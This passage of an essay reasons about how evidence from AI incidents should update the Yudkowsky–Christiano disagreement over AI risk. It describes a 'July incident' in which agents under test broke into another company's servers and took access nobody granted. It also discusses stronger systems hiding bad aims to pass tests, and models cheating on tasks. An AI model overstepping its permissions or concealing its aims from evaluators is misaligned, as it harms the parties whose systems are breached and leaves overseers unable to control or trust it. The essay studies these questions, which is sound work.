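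For these reasons the incident hardly helps to decide between Yudkowsky and Christiano. If both would have given it a probability of around 80 percent, it should not change anyone's opinion of who is right. It counts much more against someone who thought that developers could easily keep such agents under control. If that person would have given it only 20 percent, the odds shift by a factor of four in favor of the other two. These figures are invented, whereas both men had written down their probabilities for the Olympiad beforehand. Without such a record, anyone can easily say after the incident that his theory predicted it.

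The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration gave little weight to theoretical arguments but had said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The July incident demonstrated some of these abilities, since the agents took over servers and gained access nobody had given them. But OpenAI's summary of the agents' misconduct does not include copying themselves or resisting shutdown, the two examples in the question that the organizers considered among the most informative.

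Even a clear answer to such a question might move a skeptic less than a pessimist would hope. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good question with a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the chance of a yes at 20 percent. A yes would raise his estimate of catastrophe to about 3.4 percent, and a no would lower it to about 0.4 percent. He would learn something important from a yes, but his estimate would still be far below the concerned group's.

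Rosenberg and colleagues also anticipated that people would interpret the same result differently. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who expects AI to be dangerous will imagine an alarming case, while someone who doesn't will expect a case that only technically meets the definition. The July incident can be read either way. The agents broke into another company's servers on their own initiative, but with reduced safeguards and during a test that asked them to break into software.

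People with different expectations can still examine such evidence together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI for a total of six days to form their own view of what the agents had done. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra was working with Yudkowsky on a way to explain his intuitions. She and her colleagues could base their conclusions on what the agents wrote and did, which others can also check.

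### What weaker systems can show about stronger ones

Yudkowsky's main claim is about systems that could defeat their developers, and the agents in the July incident could not. OpenAI eventually noticed them and stopped the tests. Evidence from agents like these may not settle his claim, because a more capable system might behave differently for reasons unrelated to whether its aims are good.

If a system with good aims always behaves well in tests, and a weak system with bad aims hides them 30 percent of the time, then good behavior favors good aims by 10 to 3. If a much stronger system with bad aims can hide them 95 percent of the time, good behavior favors good aims by only 20 to 19, which is almost no evidence. So a test that works well now could become nearly worthless as systems get stronger, even if they keep passing it.

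It is also hard to extrapolate from bad behavior in weak systems. Some of it may come from confusion about what the developers wanted, which a more capable system might understand better. But a system can understand a restriction without caring about it, and at least some of the agents in July recognized that they might be going beyond what they were allowed to do. Fixing the failures developers can see may make a system safer, or it may leave only the hidden ones.

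This doesn't entitle a pessimist to ignore reassuring evidence while counting every alarming incident as support for his view. If an incident would make him more confident of catastrophe, its absence should make him less confident. Suppose he is 90 percent confident of catastrophe and thinks a certain kind of incident has an even chance of occurring within a year. If it would raise his confidence to 94 percent, a year without it should lower his confidence to 86 percent. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration accepted this, saying they would be less worried if evaluators had found no dangerous abilities by 2030.

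The same rule applies to an optimist who says every incident is just a mistake developers can correct. If he would have counted a summer without incidents as evidence that AI is easy to control, the July incident should make him less sure that it is.

Forecasts of whether solutions carry over from one generation of systems to the next would help. If developers found a way to stop one model from cheating on its tasks, for example, the two sides could say in advance how likely the fix is to work on a much more capable successor. If an optimist says 80 percent and a pessimist says 40, a success favors the optimist by 2 to 1, and a failure favors the pessimist by 3 to 1. This would test their views about alignment much more directly than the Olympiad did. Van Inwagen and Lewis never had a prediction of this kind to disagree about. But any system that developers can safely test this way will be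 too weak to defeat them, so Yudkowsky could accept that every solution had worked so far and still expect one to fail on the first system strong enough to do so.
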